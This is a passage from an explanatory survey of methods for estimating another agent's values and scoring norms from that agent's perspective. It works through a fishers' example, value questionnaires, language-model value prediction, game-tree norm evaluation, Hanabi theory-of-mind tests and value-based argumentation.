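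Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, cite critics who consider value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. Schwartz left context out deliberately because he defines values as applying across situations, but respondents tend to supply their own. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, interviewed 20 people about their answers. One hesitated over whether her country's security and stability mattered to her because she wondered if saying yes would make her sound like a Republican. Another thought that Koreans like her always pick something in the middle.

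The answers also leave out groundings, so Alice still wouldn't know whether Bob measures success against her catch.

### Choices and reasons in a Dutch energy survey

Liscio and colleagues tried a different approach, which was to look at what people chose on a particular issue together with the reasons they gave. Their data come from an online consultation in April and May 2020 on the energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies:

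- the municipality takes the lead
- residents do it themselves
- the market decides
- large-scale generation in a few places
- a focus on storage
- becoming a major energy supplier for the country

Participants could also explain each choice in writing, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 motivations in all. Four annotators marked the values they found in these texts and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

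To get from points to values, the researchers needed to know which values each policy serves. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 motivations for that policy. They then compared five ways of ranking a participant's values:

1. **Choices only.** Each value receives the points of every policy to which it is relevant.
2. **Motivations only.** Each value receives one point whenever the participant mentions it.
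3. **Motivations as tie-breakers.** If two values tie on choices, one that the participant mentioned goes above one that she never mentioned.
4. **Motivations over choices.** If she mentions one value in support of a policy but her choices rank an unmentioned value higher, the method treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that policy and recounts the points.
5. **Motivations compared across policies.** If she supports one policy with leadership and another with self-determination, and both values count as relevant to both policies, the method keeps each value only for the policy where she mentioned it.

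A combined version applies the fifth method, then the fourth, then the third.

Suppose a participant gives 50 points to the municipality taking the lead, 30 to residents doing it themselves and 20 to large-scale generation in a few places. She justifies the first choice by the need for leadership and the second by self-determination, but gives no reason for the third. All five values count as relevant to the first two policies, but only cost-effectiveness and nature do for the third. Her values then score as follows.

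| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Motivations only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tie-breakers | 100 | 100 | 80 (above cooperation) | 80 | 80 (above cooperation) |
| Motivations over choices | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Compared across policies | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Combined | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

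Her choices alone put cost-effectiveness and nature first, though she mentioned neither. The fifth method makes this ranking worse by taking points from the two values she did mention while leaving cooperation untouched. The fourth method then corrects this in the combined version by removing cooperation from both policies. The result ranks leadership first and self-determination second, because her points break the tie that her words left between them.

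Liscio and colleagues base the priority of motivations on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". Someone who values privacy, for example, will treat a proposal's effect on privacy as a reason for or against it. If a participant chose by weighing her values, those values should appear in her explanation. But participants may not write down every value they weigh. One who takes it for granted that public money shouldn't be wasted may see no need to write that in a box about municipal leadership, and anyone using the method will then conclude that cost had nothing to do with her choice.

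To test the methods, two evaluators who already knew the survey read participants' points and motivations and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did. The motivations-only method did almost as well as the combined one, so most of the improvement came from reading what people wrote. The fifth method on its own did slightly worse than the choices-only method.

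The comparison makes the combined method look better than it is, though. Cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six policies, so the choices-only method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, however they had divided their points. The evaluators had also read the same motivations that the better methods relied on. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs that both judged, so judging from those texts was evidently hard. Nobody asked the participants themselves, although Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking them would have been the most effective check.

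The study also can't show whether words are better evidence than deeds. Dividing points on a web form requires no sacrifice, so the study in effect compared two kinds of statement.

The study also examined whom to ask when choices and motivations conflict. In a large consultation, a language model would have to find the values in the texts, and the researchers' model made many mistakes (it scored 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect). They proposed finding the participants whose choices and texts produced the most different value rankings, asking them whether the model had identified their values correctly, and retraining it on their corrections. In a simulation that used the existing annotations as the answers, this worked no better than picking participants at random. It tended to select people who had written little, because a short text leaves most values tied and so produces a ranking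 far from the one based on choices. Correcting such a text probably does little to improve the model.

### Reactions to events

People also reveal what they care about without meaning to. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, propose a logical model for inferring values from emotions. They define an agent as feeling joy about an action and a value if she holds the value and believes that it is satisfied now but was not satisfied before the action. An observer who sees the joy and knows what it is about can therefore infer that she holds the value.

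Often the observer knows only which event caused the emotion. If a robot's user is upset after dropping a cup of coffee, she may care about the cup or about the coffee. If she later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can infer that she cared about the coffee. Luo and colleagues represent each such inference as an argument that later observations can defeat, so the robot may have to revise its conclusion if, for example, it learns that the second cup didn't break.

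Alice could use the same reasoning to work out one of Bob's groundings. Suppose he curses whenever she reaches the best spot before him. He may mind the smaller catch or losing to her. If he only shrugs when a stranger takes the spot and leaves him with an equally small catch, he probably minds losing to Alice.

She can't infer from any of this how highly Bob ranks achievement. In the model, an agent either holds a value or doesn't, so a good catch would please Bob whether achievement came first or last for him. Luo and colleagues leave the ranking of values to future work. The strength of Bob's reaction isn't enough to infer the ranking, because it also depends on how surprised he was, how much he lost and how openly he shows his feelings.

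An event that serves one value but works against another would be a better clue. If Bob is relieved when a rule prevents a fight, even though he loses the best spot as a result, he probably cares more about avoiding that fight than about that catch. The model can't represent his mixed feelings, because it assumes that each emotion concerns a single value.

### Statements about rules

Newcomers to a harbour learn many of its norms from what people tell them. Such a statement is evidence of what the speaker believes people must do, but it may be ambiguous or insincere. If a fisher tells Alice over a drink that she doesn't have to announce her spot, he may think announcing is optional or forbidden. If another fisher tells her in front of the harbourmaster that she must announce it, he may just want to stay out of trouble.

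Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, can handle both problems. It lets Alice assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them, and leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose she thinks the first fisher is 80% likely to be speaking his mind and the second only 40%. Based on the first statement, she assigns 0.8 to "not required", which covers both optional and forbidden. Based on the second, she assigns 0.4 to "required". She leaves the rest uncommitted in each case. Multiplying the figures gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for "not required", 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "required" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for no conclusion. The other 0.32 represents both men speaking their minds, which is impossible if the harbour has a single view, so Alice discards it and rescales the rest. This gives 0.71 for "not required", 0.12 for "required" and 0.18 uncommitted.

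The result depends on her reliability figures, which she can't look up. She could ask herself how often she would speak her mind in each man's position, but then any difference in candour between her and them becomes an error in her estimate. The calculation also assumes that the two statements are independent. If both men are repeating what the same person told them, Alice has only one piece of evidence.

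A listener learns only the speaker's judgment of a rule from even a sincere statement, and she still has to ask him which values lie behind it.

### Predicting values from other values

Alice and Bob won't cover every rule that anyone might propose, however long they talk. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general difficulty the value generalisation problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever show an attitude towards, yet he points out that they predict one another's values easily. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight.

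His explanation is that people value many things only as means to others. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine lowers the risk, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. The inference also runs the other way, from seeing her get the vaccine to her wanting to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

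where r(*o*) is what *o* is worth to the person for its own sake. The impact of *o* on another outcome *x* is the expected value of what happens with respect to *x* if *o* occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1 point, the total is 5.

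Alice could use this to predict what Bob would think of a rule he has never considered, such as one requiring every boat to carry a tracker. If he keeps his best spots secret to protect his catch, and believes a tracker would reveal them, he will probably object.

De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for how much a person values any outcome, not only for abstract standards such as security. His method therefore lets Alice extend what she knows about Bob to new outcomes, but it needs Bob's basic priorities as an input. She can't infer whether he puts fairness above wealth from knowing that he wants to stay healthy.

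It also requires those priorities to be consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no numbers assigned to the three outcomes can describe his preferences. A smoker who cares about his health and knows the risks is a subtler case. The formula can accommodate him by giving smoking a high value for its own sake, but only after someone has seen him smoke. A prediction based only on his concern for his health would have been wrong. De Font-Reaulx also discusses a smoker, but that smoker falsely believes smoking is nearly harmless, and his values are coherent.

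De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. Even if brains work this way, a person's calculations could start from different priorities on different days. In interviews by Yun and colleagues, one participant said she flip-flopped on some issues. Another gave the top "like me" rating to two chatbot answers written to express opposite outlooks, and said they didn't contradict each other.

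The scorpion is an easy case, because almost everyone wants to avoid being stung. De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with catastrophes that threaten things nearly everyone wants, and the method should work well for those. Disputes over norms tend to arise where people's basic priorities differ or one person's priorities conflict. In those cases, the method gives at best a first guess, which Bob should be able to overrule by saying otherwise.

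### Language models as estimators

A language model can read what Bob has written and predict his answers to a values questionnaire. Yun and colleagues tested this in summer 2025 with 20 participants, who talked with a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. A model then predicted each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions matched the participants' own ratings exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation across values was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

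Coming within one point on a six-point scale is not very demanding. Random guesses would do so 44% of the time if a person's ratings were spread evenly over the scale. A better test is whether the model could identify which people cared more about a value. For freedom of thought, its ratings came within one point 74.6% of the time, but its agreement with participants after correcting for chance was only 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement. Presumably both the model and most participants rated that value highly. The model's highest scores on this measure were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement.

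The researchers also had the model answer questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. Converted to percentages, the ratings were 77% for answers based on the chats, 73% for answers based only on the participant's 19 questionnaire scores, and 51% for answers based on random values. A month of chats therefore improved little on the questionnaire scores, and a model can also get higher ratings by copying someone's style. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either, 75% preferred the one from their own questionnaire.

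Some of the errors came from treating silence as indifference. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think the model was right. Liscio and colleagues' fourth method makes a similar mistake when it discounts a value that the participant didn't write about. *Value Faces* (2026), which uses language models to rate a person's values separately for different relationships, tells the models to mark a value as "no data" if the conversation has no evidence about it. The models' profiles correlated with one another at 0.81 on average, but the models may share the same errors.

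Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in tests of inferring values from text. In *EAVIT* (2025), GPT-4 played 20 people based on their questionnaire answers, and the researchers then tried to recover those answers from what it wrote. Success shows that GPT-4's text retained the information it was given, but real people's writing may not express their values as clearly.

A model with little information about a person may rely on what it knows about similar people. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other characteristics of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They asked the models to predict each person's answers to 55 questions, which covered social and political attitudes but did not ask for a ranking of values. The profiles made five of the seven models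 more accurate, by 0.03 to 0.27 in correlation. But the same five models also shifted their predictions towards the typical answers of each person's group. GPT-5.1's prediction was closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were in 80.8% of cases, compared with about 50% when the researchers replaced the prediction with another group member's answers.

Some reliance on group averages is unavoidable. If Alice knows only that Bob is a 50-year-old fisher, her most accurate guess about his values will usually be close to the average for such people. That guess will be wrong wherever Bob is unusual, so it would be a mistake to treat it as knowledge of him.

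Replacing the profiles with conversations reduced the stereotyping in all seven models, and for GPT-5.1 the figure fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues see this as better preserving people's individuality, but GPT-5.1 also became less accurate at predicting individuals' answers. Its predictions correlated with people's real answers at 0.584 when it had no information about them, 0.613 with a profile, and 0.539 or 0.574 with a conversation, depending on the topic. Most of the conversations were synthetic, written by a model from the respondents' profiles, so they probably contained little about anyone's personal values. In a check on 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also moved away from group averages, but the check did not measure accuracy.

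### When to trust words over deeds

Bob has a reason to mislead Alice if he knows she will use his answers to draft a rule. He might exaggerate how much he cares about the best spot so that she offers him more to give it up. She should then give more weight to choices that took effort or sacrifice, such as making a long trip to avoid a quarrel. What he said before the negotiation, or to people with no influence over the rules, is also better evidence than what he says while negotiating.

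People can mislead themselves as well. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues described talking himself into choosing a PhD, and thought his chats still revealed a wish to be rich. He suspected that people answer questionnaires in ways that make them feel better. A person may be rationalising if their reasons appear only after the choice, or change when challenged while the choice stays the same. A model that reads a person's casual messages may detect such a pattern, but its fluent account of their hidden motives could be a rationalisation too.

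A gap between what people say and what they do doesn't always mean the words are false. Another participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model inferred a 2. She thought the 2 was fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it. Someone like her may lack the money or time to act, or may think that acting alone is pointless.

The evidence Alice should prefer therefore depends on what she wants to predict. Suppose Bob says he wants to protect the fish stocks but takes as much as he can, because someone else will catch whatever he leaves. To predict how much he will take tomorrow, Alice should rely on what he has done. But a binding limit on everyone's catch would remove his reason for overfishing, so what he says may better predict whether he would support one.

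## Computing how well a norm serves another agent's values

Once Alice has estimated what Bob believes and values, she can use that estimate to judge a rule that neither of them has tried. Montes gives a procedure for this that a software agent can run on demand. The procedure takes a set of norms, a value and a perspective, and returns a number from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that, from that perspective, the norms lead to outcomes that fully satisfy the value, and −1 means that the outcomes strongly oppose it.

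The number is an average over the possible outcomes:

Alignment(*N*, *v*, *P*) = Σ Pr(*z*) × *f*(*z*)

Here *N* is the set of norms, *v* the value and *P* the perspective. Pr(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z* when the norms are in force, and *f*(*z*) is the score that the grounding of *v* gives that outcome from perspective *P*. If a norm has a 75% chance of leading to an outcome that scores 0.8 and a 25% chance of leading to one that scores −0.6, its alignment is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.45.

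Montes presents the plain average as one of several options. An agent could give disastrous outcomes extra weight, so that a small chance of disaster counted for more than its probability alone would justify. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines a related measure over paths through a world, which gives how much more one norm is aligned with a value than another. Relative scores would be enough for Alice if she only wanted to know which rule Bob would prefer.

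### Predicting what happens under a rule

To find the probabilities, the agent needs a description of the situation that a program can process. Montes writes it in a language designed for the purpose, with rules that specify who can take part, which roles they have, what each role may do, and what follows from each combination of actions. The rules already in force have priority 0 and a proposed norm has a higher priority, so the norm overrides them wherever they conflict. Alice can therefore try out a norm by adding a few lines and drop it by deleting them.

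When a norm punishes an action rather than making it impossible, the language assigns a probability to the punishment. If that probability is 30%, the action's usual consequences have a combined probability of 70%, in the same proportions as before.

A program then builds a game tree, a branching diagram with a path for every sequence of moves and chance events. Alice's agent assigns each fisher a material payoff, such as money or fish, for the outcome at the end of each path. To predict which paths the fishers will take, the agent looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium. It starts with the last decisions in the tree and finds moves that neither fisher would gain by changing alone. It replaces that part of the tree with the average payoffs those moves lead to, then works backwards in the same way to the start. This rules out threats that a fisher wouldn't carry out.

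The program can predict that a norm won't work as intended. Montes tried the program on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and it predicted that both would cheat in every round. A rule against cheating more than twice in a row led to some cooperation and higher payoffs for both. In another game, a monitor could punish cheats at a cost to itself, but the program predicted that the monitor wouldn't do so. Montes then added a second monitor, who could punish the first for not punishing cheats. The program predicted that the second monitor wouldn't punish anyone either, so the cheating continued.

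A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If both fishers would rather take the poorer spot than fight, it may be equally stable for Alice or Bob to have the best spot. The scores then depend on which equilibrium the program picks. The work of building the tree also grows exponentially with the number of agents and rounds, so it is manageable for two fishers but probably not for a whole harbour.

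### Switching to another agent's view

Alice's agent stores its beliefs as facts and rules. Some of the rules are about Bob, and have the form "Bob believes *F* if these conditions hold". Groundings are stored in the same place, so a single swap can replace both the facts that Bob has and the formula he applies to them. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Add the proposed norms to the default rules.
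2. Build the game tree and attach the payoffs.
3. Find the equilibrium, and multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of each outcome.
4. Take one outcome, add the facts that describe it to Alice's beliefs, and save a copy of those beliefs.
5. Replace the beliefs with everything Alice thinks Bob believes, including his groundings.
6. Score the outcome, multiply the score by the outcome's probability, and add the result to a running total.
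7. Restore Alice's beliefs, remove the facts about that outcome, and go on to the next one.

For Alice's own verdict, the agent skips the swap in step 5.

Two agents who use the same formula for a value can score an outcome differently if they know different facts. Suppose three fishers catch 6, 6 and 0 units, and Alice thinks Bob knows only about the first two catches. Alice measures equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, so she scores the outcome 0.33. If Bob uses the same formula, Alice would expect him to score it 1, because the two catches she thinks he knows about are equal.

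Step 5 replaces all of Alice's beliefs with the ones she ascribes to Bob, so anything she fails to ascribe to him is missing from his view. Listing everything he knows would be tedious. In the fishers' example, Alice instead assumes that he shares all her beliefs except in one situation, but this risks crediting him with things that only she knows.

### The fishers' groundings

Montes adapted the fishing game from a theoretical analysis of how communities make rules for shared resources. Two fishers each leave the shore for one of two spots, one more productive than the other. Under the default rules, if they meet at the same spot, each can stay or leave, and they may fight over it. Under the race rule ("first in time, first in right"), whoever reaches a spot first has the right to fish there. Under the announcement rule, the original game picks the announcer at random, but Montes always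 picks Alice.

Alice evaluates the three rules on five values, using these groundings for herself and for Bob.

| Value | Alice's grounding | Grounding she ascribes to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1 − 2 × the Gini index of their gains | 2 × (smaller gain ÷ larger gain) − 1, or −1 if the smaller gain isn't positive |
| Achievement | Her gain ÷ the yield of the best spot | (2/π) × arctan(his gain − her gain) |
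| Power | 1 if she wins a fight or race, −1 if she loses one, otherwise 0 | The same, with Bob in her place |
| Benevolence | 1 if there was no fight or race, otherwise −1 | The same |
| Conformity | 1 if she announces a spot and goes there, −1 if she announces one and goes elsewhere, otherwise 0 | The same, with Bob in her place |

The arctangent converts any lead or deficit to a score between −1 and 1. A lead of one unit gives Bob a score of 0.5, a lead of five gives 0.87, and a lead of seven gives 0.91, so the first unit raises the score far more than the seventh. The score also depends on the unit they use to count the fish. If they counted in half-units, a lead of one would become a lead of two and score 0.70. Alice's own measure of achievement is a ratio, so changing the unit doesn't affect it.

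Alice assumes Bob overlooks her travel costs, so the only belief she doesn't expect him to share is the one about her gain when they are at different spots.

### The results

These are the scores that Montes reports. The columns for Bob show Alice's estimates of his scores.

| Value | Default: Alice | Default: Bob | Race: Alice | Race: Bob | Announcement: Alice | Announcement: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
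| Equality | 0.50 | −0.51 | 0.76 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 | −0.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 | −0.57 | 0.09 | −0.73 | 3.84 | 0.13 |

Alice assumes that Bob interprets power and conformity as she does, yet their scores for these values differ. The formulas in the thesis mention Alice by name, so Bob's scores would equal hers if he used them word for word. But the power scores have opposite signs, which makes sense only if the program puts Bob in Alice's place, so that her win is his loss. The gap between 0.24 and 0.23 is presumably due to rounding. The same substitution explains the conformity scores. Alice gets 1 for keeping to her announcement, while Bob gets 0 because he never has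 the chance to make one. The benevolence scores are identical because a fight counts the same whoever wins it.

The default rule's score of −0.02 for benevolence is an average of 1s and −1s, so it means that the fishers fight about 51% of the time, not that the outcomes are neutral. If every fight has a winner, the power scores imply that Alice wins a fight in 32% of all cases and loses one in 19%. Under the race rule there is always a race, and Alice wins only 38% of the time. Someone who thought a fight could turn deadly would want to know more than the average score before accepting the default rule.

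Some of the payoffs can also be reconstructed from the scores. The scores for the race and announcement rules fit a game in which the best spot yields 10 units, the other spot yields 5, and moving between them subtracts 2. The winner of a race then gains 10, and the loser moves to the other spot and gains 3. When Bob wins, however, he thinks Alice has gained 5, because he doesn't know that moving reduces her gain. That makes his ratio of gains 0.5 rather than 0.3, and his equality score for that outcome 0 rather than −0.4. Averaged over wins and losses, his equality score is −0.15. If he knew, it would be −0.40, so the race rule looks fairer to him than it is.

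Alice's own equality scores do not fit her formula. Under the announcement rule, Bob's equality score of 0.00 implies that he gains half as much as Alice. The Gini index for two such people is 1/6, which gives Alice an equality score of 0.67, but the table lists 0.84. For the race rule, the reconstructed payoffs give 0.46, but the table lists 0.76. Either the program calculates the index differently or the table has an error. Alice's preferred rule is the same either way. With an equality score of 0.67, the announcement rule would still total 3.67, while the default rule could not exceed 1.59 even with the maximum equality score of 1.

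### What the scores say about the three rules

Alice can compare the rules without adding up each rule's scores by checking whether any rule is dominated. One rule dominates another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. A rule is Pareto optimal if no other rule dominates it. Economists usually apply this idea to the interests of different people, but here Alice applies it to one person's values.

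Montes calls the announcement rule Pareto optimal for Alice, and says that all three rules are Pareto optimal for Bob as she models him. Both statements are correct, but the default rule is also Pareto optimal for Alice, because it scores 0.13 on power and the announcement rule scores 0. The race rule is not, because the announcement rule beats it on all five values. Alice therefore has to decide how much each value matters before she can choose between the announcement and default rules. On the published scores, power would have to count about 22 times as much as each of her other values for her to prefer the default rule.

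The announcement rule also ranks first for both fishers when the scores are added up, so Montes has Alice propose it in a negotiation. Bob's ranking assumes that his values have equal weight, and the announcement rule comes last for him if achievement counts double.

Bob's total is low partly because Alice is always the announcer. If they tossed a coin for the role each day, and Bob also kept to his announcements, his achievement scores of 0.87 and −0.87 would cancel out over time and his conformity score would rise to 0.5. His total would rise from 0.13 to 1.50, while Alice's would fall from 3.84 to 3.09.

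### What Alice thinks Bob thinks she thinks

The procedure can repeat the swap in step 5. Alice can first adopt the beliefs she thinks Bob has, then the beliefs she thinks he attributes to her. Montes calls such a sequence of agents, here Bob and then Alice, a viewpoint. A viewpoint can be any length, but it can't start with the agent doing the calculation or list the same agent twice in a row. Psychologists call reasoning about Bob's beliefs first-order theory of mind, and reasoning about what he thinks someone else believes second-order theory of mind.

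The race rule shows why the second step can be useful. On the reconstructed payoffs, Alice gains 10 when she wins and 3 when she loses, and her achievement score is 0.57. Bob thinks she gains 5 when she loses, so if he knows how she measures achievement, he will estimate her score at about 0.69. So if Alice complains about the rule, Bob may think she is exaggerating. If she has worked out what he thinks of her position, she knows to mention the cost of travel first.

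The number of viewpoints grows quickly with depth. In a group of five, each agent has 4 first-order viewpoints, 16 second-order ones and 64 third-order ones. Some earlier programs kept a separate set of beliefs for each agent they modelled, which would become unmanageable at greater depths. Montes's agent stores only its own beliefs and works out other agents' beliefs when it needs them. This saves memory but doesn't improve accuracy. Alice's second-order estimate relies on her estimate of Bob, so any mistake about Bob is likely to carry over into it.

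There is some evidence that higher orders of theory of mind soon stop being useful. Montes cites simulations of competitive games by de Weerd and colleagues, in which first- and second-order reasoning gave a clear advantage, but the gains from higher orders did not justify the added complexity. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* reports evidence that excessive theory of mind leads to something like paranoia, in which an agent sees hidden intentions where there are none. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly conflict, as the fishers' do.

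### A test in a card game

Montes used the card game Hanabi to test TomAbd, the agent model that the system uses to adopt other agents' views. In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from one to five. Each card correctly added to a pile earns a point, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and can spend a limited supply of tokens to give each other hints about colour or number.

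A good hint conveys more than its literal content. Suppose the red pile has reached three, and Bob tells Alice that one of her cards is red. If he hints only about playable cards, the card must be the red four. A TomAbd agent reaches this conclusion by adopting Bob's view and searching for facts about Alice's hand that would have led him to give that hint. It discards any explanation that contradicts what it already knows, then returns to its own view with the remaining explanations. Reasoning backwards from an observation to an explanation is called abduction.

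For each team size, Montes ran 500 games with this reasoning switched on and 500 with it switched off, using the same shuffled decks.

| Players | Average score without | Average score with | Average improvement in score | Points per hint without | Points per hint with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.57 | 18.61 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.52 | 17.97 | 45% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.23 | 16.50 | 49% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
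| 5 | 9.23 | 14.42 | 59% | 0.33 | 0.62 |

A player needs two hints, one for colour and one for number, to learn exactly what a card is, so players who rely only on the literal content of hints should earn about half a point per hint. The reasoning raised every team from below that level to above it, and each use took a fraction of a second.

In two-player games, the reasoning also roughly doubled the standard deviation of the scores, from 2.93 to 5.92. Montes doesn't explain this increase. It may occur because players who trust a wrong inference play the wrong card, and a team that does this three times scores zero. The scores were well below the average of 24.6 that the best Hanabi programs had reached by then, though Montes used only beginners' conventions and wasn't trying to set a record.

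The experiment shows that an agent can gain a lot from reconstructing what others know. It is much weaker evidence about whether Alice can judge a rule by Bob's values. All the players ran the same program, so each knew exactly how the others chose their hints. They also all wanted the same thing. Alice has neither advantage when she deals with Bob. The experiment also used only first-order reasoning, and the players didn't have to estimate each other's values.

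Later studies have used Hanabi to test language models, including their second-order reasoning. In an example from *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026), a partner hints at a card that the player must not play yet, and the player has to work out what the partner thinks she knows to see this. The study also includes situations where the player has to recognise that there is no such trick, which tests for the kind of over-reading that Alon describes.

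In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), twelve language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, wrote down their reasoning whenever they gave a hint, and another language model graded it after the game. They scored between 62 and 87 out of 100 for first-order reasoning and between 21 and 72 for second-order reasoning. Every model scored at least 11 points lower on second-order reasoning. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the absolute scores are out of date, and it isn't clear whether the gap has closed. The scores also depend on how well the grading model could judge the reasoning.

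### Where the method relies on Alice

Alice's forecast of what the fishers will do stays the same when she adopts Bob's perspective, because the procedure derives it from the material payoffs she assigns and not from anyone's values. So Alice can believe that Bob strongly dislikes contests and still predict that he will race her every time.

This can change how a rule is judged. On the reconstructed payoffs, Bob wins 62% of the races and gains an average of 7.3 units by racing, compared with 5 if he went straight to the poorer spot. If he would give up more than 2.3 units to avoid a race, he would therefore leave the best spot to Alice. She would gain 10 and he would gain 5 without a contest, as happens under the announcement rule. Bob's total for the race rule would rise from −0.73 to 0.13, the same as for the announcement rule. The race rule comes last for him only because his actions in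 the program don't depend on the values it ascribes to him.

Montes acknowledges this restriction and notes that the procedure could easily use Bob's payoffs and his way of predicting behaviour in place of Alice's, but Alice would then need to know much more about him. Montes also leaves to future work how values should influence agents' decisions within the game. Until someone adds this, the method is most reliable for rules that leave people little choice, or where people's material interests and values favour the same actions.

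Alice's estimate also depends on rules about Bob that a programmer wrote by hand. The fishers' example doesn't test whether Bob measures achievement by his lead over Alice. The methods of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could learn groundings from data, but they learn one grounding for everybody. To learn one for Bob alone, Alice would need him to make many comparisons on each value separately.

An agent could also account for its uncertainty about another agent's values. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that keep a probability distribution over another agent's characteristics instead of having those characteristics written into them. Alice could do the same with Bob's groundings. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that he measures achievement by his lead and a 30% chance that he measures it by his own catch, as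 she does. The announcement rule scores −0.87 on the first reading and 0.5 on the second, so its expected score would be −0.46. If the two readings ranked the rules differently, she would also know to ask him how he measures achievement.

Bob may change too, which would make fixed rules about him outdated. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would have an agent keep separate records of what it has perceived and what it thinks the other agent has perceived. It could also store its models of the other agent from different times and compare them. In the proposal's example, two agents each follow a norm under certain conditions, then lose contact. When they meet again, one breaks the norm. The other could punish the violator immediately, or take the violator's perspective and try to find out whether its preferences have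 changed.

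## Testing which arguments about a norm another agent would accept

Alice could also predict what Bob will think of a rule without scoring any outcomes. People who disagree about a rule usually give each other reasons, but a reason that convinces one of them may not convince the other because they rank values differently. Value-based argumentation is a method for working out which reasons a particular listener would accept. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, builds the method on an earlier framework by Phan Minh Dung.

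Dung's framework represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. One argument attacks another by giving a reason to reject it. The framework identifies sets of arguments that a person could defend together. No argument in such a set attacks another member, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. If two arguments attack each other, a person could defend either one, and the framework gives no reason to choose between them.

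Bench-Capon adds a value that each argument promotes and an audience (a term from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman) that ranks the values. Someone who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality may agree that lower taxes would encourage enterprise, and that enterprise is good. But if she ranks equality above enterprise, the argument from enterprise doesn't defeat the argument from equality for her. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so it succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

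To find out which arguments stand for an audience:

1. Delete every attack that fails for that audience.
2. Accept the arguments that nothing attacks any longer.
3. Strike out the arguments that the accepted ones attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with what is left.

This gives exactly one answer if the audience ranks all the values and no loop of attacks contains only arguments for the same value.

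### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon fall into a coma. Carla is out, so he enters her house and uses some of hers. The legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie both discussed whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything. Bench-Capon reduces their debate to four arguments:

- **Necessity** (life): Hal may take the insulin to save his life.
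- **Ownership** (property): it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. This attacks necessity.
- **Compensation** (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks ownership.
- **Poverty** (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, so he need not pay even if he can. This attacks compensation.

| | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
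|---|---|---|
| Ownership attacks necessity | Fails | Succeeds |
| Compensation attacks ownership | Succeeds if compensation stands | Succeeds |
| Poverty attacks compensation | Succeeds | Fails |
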